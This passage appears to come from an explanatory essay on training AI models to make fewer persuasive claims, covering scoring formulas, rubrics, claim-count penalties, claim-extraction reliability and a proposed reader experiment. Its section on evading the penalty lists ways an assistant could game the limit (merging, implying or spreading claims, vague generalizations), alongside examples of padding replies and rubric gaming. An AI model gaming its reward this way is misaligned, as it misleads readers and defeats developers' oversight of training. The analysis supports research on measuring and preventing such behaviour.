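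Training for persuasion can add claims too. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2025 increased the number of claims per conversation by 1.15 for open-source models. For the commercial models in their third experiment, the increase was only 0.32, which could be due to chance.

### Scores that reward more facts

Researchers who want to make long answers more accurate face a problem, which is that an assistant can get a perfect accuracy score by stating one safe fact. Wei and colleagues proposed a score in 2024, called F1@K, that also rewards completeness. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, define it this way:

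- Precision (P) is the number of claims that evidence supports, divided by the total number of claims.
- Recall (R) is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. K is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer.
- F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or zero if evidence supports none of the claims.

Here are two invented replies with K set to 64, one of the values in *HalluLens* (2025):

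| | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| Long reply | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The long reply scores four times as high as the short one, even though it contains 16 unsupported claims and the short one contains none. This affects how real models rank. *HalluLens* reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8%, but scored 73.5 on F1@64, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

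A smaller K would remove most of this pressure. With K set to 3, 25 supported claims would earn the same full marks as three, so the score would neither reward nor discourage extra true claims.

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the models they tested made on each type of question, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses a median. This could push claim counts up over time, because if developers train their models to reach the median, the next group of models will make more claims and raise the median.

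Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, avoided K and rewarded three things separately:

Reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total. W is 1 if a model judge prefers the reply to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance matter compared with precision. These are the results of training a small Llama model with different versions of the reward:

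| What the reward included | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Preferred to the original model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three, with little weight on detail | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
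| All three, with more weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

Rewarding the model for precision and detail produced the most accurate but least useful replies, because the model learned to add true statements that barely answered the question. In an early run, when someone asked who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

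When rewarded for precision and relevance, the model made about 40 claims per reply instead of 46, but more of them were true. So training for accuracy can shorten a list somewhat by removing false claims. But this reward doesn't discourage adding another true and relevant claim, however many the reader has already seen.

The formula even gives long lists slightly higher scores, because the researchers added 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero. Three claims that are all true score 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 for precision, while 25 true claims score 25 ÷ 26 = 0.96. The added 1 makes little difference to replies with 40 claims, but a developer who wanted replies with three would have to change the formula.

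### Asking for fewer claims

The simplest option is to tell the assistant to make fewer claims. In *Just the Facts*, an instruction to be brief cut claims by about a third. But models follow exact limits badly, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues had to reset each model's word target every day in their 2026 experiments. They used this formula:

New target = (goal − share of messages collected × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share of messages collected)

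A developer could use an instruction to control the average number of claims in the same way. But an assistant that averages five claims per reply might send fifteen to one person and none to two others, and the average doesn't help the person who gets fifteen. An instruction is therefore an easy way to test whether fewer claims help, but it doesn't enforce a limit well.

### Principles and rubrics

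A developer could also write the norm as a principle and use it in training. A model would compare pairs of replies and pick the one that follows the principle better, and the assistant would learn to write replies like the winners. The principle might read:

> When you argue for a conclusion that informed people dispute, start with the few claims most likely to change this reader's decision, whichever side those claims support. Describe the best case against your conclusion. Always mention serious risks. Offer more evidence, and give as much as the reader asks for.

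A principle can cover cases that a numerical limit can't, such as a reply to a patient in which the sixth claim warns about a drug interaction. Its weakness is that the model comparing replies has a lot of room to interpret "few" and "most likely". If that model is biased toward long, specific replies, it may classify all twelve claims in a reply as likely to change the reader's decision.

A rubric reduces this freedom by turning the principle into separate questions:

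- Does the reply start with a claim that could change the reader's decision?
- Does it include claims that would make no difference to the decision?
- Does it describe the strongest opposing argument accurately?
- Does it mention every serious risk?
- Could the reader check its main claim in ten minutes?

People can answer the same questions about a sample of replies, which would show where the model's scores are unreliable. A developer should also test the scoring by adding nine true but minor claims to a good reply. If the score goes up, the rubric is rewarding replies for packing in claims, which it was meant to reduce.

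An assistant could still learn to satisfy a rubric without being helpful. For example, it might add "Some people disagree" to every reply to earn a point for mentioning the other side. The rubric's question about the opposing argument is therefore whether the reply describes it accurately, and the person or model scoring the reply needs to know what the strongest opposing argument is.

### Penalizing extra claims

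A training penalty makes the limit explicit. The easiest penalty to apply is on word count, because a computer can measure it exactly. But cutting words doesn't necessarily cut claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a length penalty meant to encourage "concise, information-dense answers," so an assistant trained with it could pack the same claims into fewer words.

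A length penalty can also make a model less accurate and more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell as replies got longer. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170 and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. The researchers suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score unhedged replies as confident. They tested only one small model, but the drop in accuracy is large.

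A developer could penalize claims instead:

New reward = old reward − λ × max(0, C − k)

Here C is the number of claims, k is the number allowed without a penalty, and λ is the penalty for each claim beyond k. Suppose a reward model scores a reply with twelve claims at 7.0 and one with three claims at 6.5. If k is 5 and λ is 0.1, the long reply loses 0.7 and drops to 6.3, below the short one. If λ is 0.05, it loses 0.35 and stays ahead at 6.65. The developer has to set λ high enough to offset the reward model's bias toward extra facts, but not so high that the assistant leaves out facts that matter.

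This penalty would also apply to evidence against the assistant's conclusion. An assistant that had already given five reasons for closing Millbrook's main street would be penalized for adding that deliveries would take longer. C should therefore count only claims that support the assistant's conclusion, excluding serious risks and anything the user asked for. A model would have to classify the claims, and it would sometimes make mistakes.

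### How could a model evade the penalty?

Training favors whatever reduces the penalty without reducing the rest of the reward, so an assistant could learn to evade the limit even though nobody intended it to. It could do this in several ways:

| Method | Example | How to count it properly |
|---|---|---|
| Merging claims | "Takings rose 8 percent, shopper numbers rose 15 percent, and noise fell by half" counts once if the tool counts sentences | Split sentences into claims first |
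| Implying claims | "Has any shopkeeper in Aldersey asked for the cars back?" contains no claim but suggests that none has | Include what a careful reader would take the reply to mean |
| Spreading claims over turns | Five claims in each of five replies make 25 | Count across the conversation |
| Generalizing | "Closures have worked everywhere" replaces ten claims about particular towns | Check broad claims more strictly |

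Each solution has drawbacks. Counting implied claims requires more judgment than counting stated ones, so the results will be less consistent. Counting across the whole conversation would penalize an assistant for answering follow-up questions. Exempting those answers would let the assistant get around the limit by ending every reply with a tempting offer, such as "Do you want to hear what happened to shop takings?"

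To find out whether a penalty has worked, developers need to look at what the assistant writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of existing replies can't show whether a correction has removed a bias, replaced it with another or gone too far, because the trained model may write replies unlike any in the set. They also found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to confirm success.

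They recommend trying a correction on at least two different starting models, then measuring correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Sycophancy should be measured because it can accompany brevity. In their analysis of replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. However, their own length penalty caused no clear increase in sycophancy.

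If developers penalize an assistant for the number of claims it makes, they should also measure how often it mentions opposing evidence and how many claims it implies without stating them. If stated claims fall from twelve to five while implied claims rise from two to nine, the reader still has fourteen claims to check and will find it harder to identify them.

### Can a machine count claims reliably?

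All of these methods except a plain instruction or a word limit depend to some extent on recognizing claims, and a penalty depends on counting them. In the 2025 political experiments, GPT-4o's counts had a correlation of 0.87 with the fact-checkers', but this may somewhat overstate how well GPT-4o counts claims. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the 198 messages so that their claim counts were spread evenly from 0 to 10, and messages with very different counts are easier to rank. The messages also all came from a single version of GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on a message with 20 claims or on one written to evade a counter.

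The number of claims counted depends heavily on how finely a method splits sentences. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, ran several splitting methods on the same AI-written biographies. Counting only claims the text actually made, one method found an average of 20.0 per biography and another found 42.3. The same biography could therefore pass a 30-claim cap under one method and fail it under the other.

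Some of the extra claims add nothing. Song and colleagues describe a tool that split a statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. *Core* (2024) introduced a filter for obvious and repeated claims, because they can inflate accuracy scores. When *DnDScore* (2024) applied this filter to the output of different splitting methods, the average numbers of claims were all between 19 and 25. Any claim count should therefore exclude duplicates.

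People also disagree about where one claim ends and the next begins. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) ask how many facts are in "The dog was brown and very tall." They wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents into facts and revised them several times, but people and models still differed widely in how finely they split sentences.

Agreement can be much better when the task is narrower. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) reports that people looking for claims in research papers agreed on how many claims a sentence contained in 93% of the cases they shared. But most sentences in that study contained no claim, and a reply written to persuade will have many more sentences that are hard to split.

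Cheaper tools for extracting claims miss more of them. *Peerify* (2026) scored several models on extracting claims from reviews of scientific papers, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-5-mini scored 0.915 and a cheaper option scored 0.707, mostly because it missed claims. If developers used the cheaper option to penalize an assistant during training, the assistant could learn to phrase its claims in ways that the tool misses. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the assistant with a different tool from the one they used in training, as Chen and colleagues did.

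The computation required is less of an obstacle. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a typical 14-sentence answer contains 23 claims, and checking them all takes about 60 calls to models and search engines and roughly 100 seconds. A penalty on the number of claims would need only the 14 calls that find them. Chen and colleagues cut the whole process to less than five seconds per answer by running the steps in parallel.

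A fixed limit would affect some kinds of writing much more than others. Song and colleagues found about 2.1 claims per sentence in AI-written biographies, 1.7 in simple explanations and 0.03 in stories. Developers would do better to compare an assistant's claim count before and after training, using the same questions and tool, than to aim for one number in all writing.

### An experiment that changes only the number of claims

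Before training an assistant to make fewer claims, developers should find out whether fewer claims help readers. An experiment could test this with 500-word replies that contain 3, 8 or 25 true claims.

The researchers would need questions with known answers that many people are unsure about, and enough true facts to argue for either answer. For example, Venus is hotter than Mercury, but a writer could make a good case for Mercury. Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun, its days are hot enough to melt lead, and it has no thick clouds to reflect sunlight. Some participants would read an argument for Venus and others an argument for Mercury. Before and after reading, they would rate the likelihood of each answer from 0 to 100.

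For each answer, the researchers would collect 25 facts and have two fact-checkers confirm them. They would then draw the 3 or 8 claims for each shorter list at random, separately for each participant. If they always used the best three, the short list would have better claims as well as fewer. A developer would want to keep the best three in practice, so a separate group should receive those.

If all replies are the same length, a reply with three claims has to spend about 165 words on each. The researchers could fill the space with explanations that add no facts in one version and neutral remarks about the question in another, to see whether the type of filler affects the result. At equal length, adding claims also raises their density, from 0.6 to 5 per 100 words, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the number of claims from that of density. Repeating the experiment with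 1,000-word replies would help.

The main measure would be how far people move toward true conclusions minus how far they move toward false ones. Persuasion alone would be a poor measure, because a cap on claims that made an assistant less convincing about everything would look like a success.

The researchers would also ask people to list the claims they remembered and name the best argument on the other side. Remembering two of the three claims lets someone reconsider the conclusion later, which they couldn't do if they remembered only that there were many reasons. Asking the same questions a month later would show whether the differences last.

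### How many people would it need?

Suppose answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points between two groups, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of people in each group is:

2 × 7.85 × 20² ÷ 2² = 1,570

The 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and the 80% chance of detection. Three claim counts and two kinds of conclusion would make six groups, with 9,420 people in total.

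That is enough to compare any two groups, but the main result, whether 25 claims are worse than 3, compares two differences. This involves four groups, which adds random error. With 1,570 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 2.8 points or more. To detect 2 points, they would need 3,140 responses per group. They could get these from the same 9,420 people by having each person answer two questions, one after reading an argument for the right answer and the other after reading an argument for the wrong answer.

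A difference of two points would be meaningful. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, single 200-word messages moved opinions by about 7 points, and conversations with the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive.

The follow-up could detect only large differences. If about 40% of the effect remained after a month, as in the 2025 experiments, a difference of 2 points would shrink to 0.8, and detecting it would take about 9,800 people per group. Waiting longer would require even more people, since most of the AI's effect in the 2026 experiments had disappeared after five to ten months.

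The follow-up also creates an ethical problem, because researchers should tell participants the right answers, but doing so immediately would ruin the later measurement. That is a good reason to ask about planets rather than medicines, since a false belief about planets is less likely to harm anyone in the meantime. Participants have little reason to think hard about planets, though, so the researchers should pay them for correct answers.

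### Which results would favor a cap?

Here is an invented set of results that would support a limit of about eight claims:

| Claims | Movement toward true conclusions (points) | Movement toward false conclusions (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 25 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

Going from 8 claims to 25 makes true conclusions 2 points more convincing and false ones 5 points more convincing. The case for a cap would be even stronger if people who read 25 claims remembered fewer of the important ones or were less able to name an opposing argument.

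But the difference gives equal weight to true and false conclusions, and a good assistant argues for true ones much more often. If it is right 90% of the time, 25 claims move people toward the truth by 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 10 = 9.8 points on average, compared with 8.5 for 8 claims. With these figures, the cap helps only if the assistant is right less than about 71% of the time. The threshold is higher if false beliefs do more harm than true ones do good. A developer might want a cap on hard or disputed questions but not where the assistant is very reliable.

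Other results would count against a cap:

- **More claims help the truth more.** If 25 claims increased movement toward true conclusions by 5 points and toward false ones by 1, a cap would leave people worse informed.
- **The number makes no difference.** If all three versions had the same effects, with small margins of error, then length, speed or the quality of the claims probably explains the earlier findings. Limiting claims alone would achieve little.
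- **A warning works as well.** The researchers could add a version with 25 claims and a sentence saying that there is also a strong case for the other answer. If it protected people from false conclusions as well as the short version did, an assistant could keep all its claims.

If experiments with fixed texts favored a cap, that would justify a trial with a trained assistant, which people can question and which could learn to evade a penalty. Developers could randomly assign volunteers an assistant with or without the norm and let them ask it their own questions for a month. Experts would then review a sample of the conversations for important facts the assistant omitted. If the assistant with the norm left out more warnings about drug interactions, for example, developers should change the norm before releasing it, even if the volunteers preferred the shorter replies.
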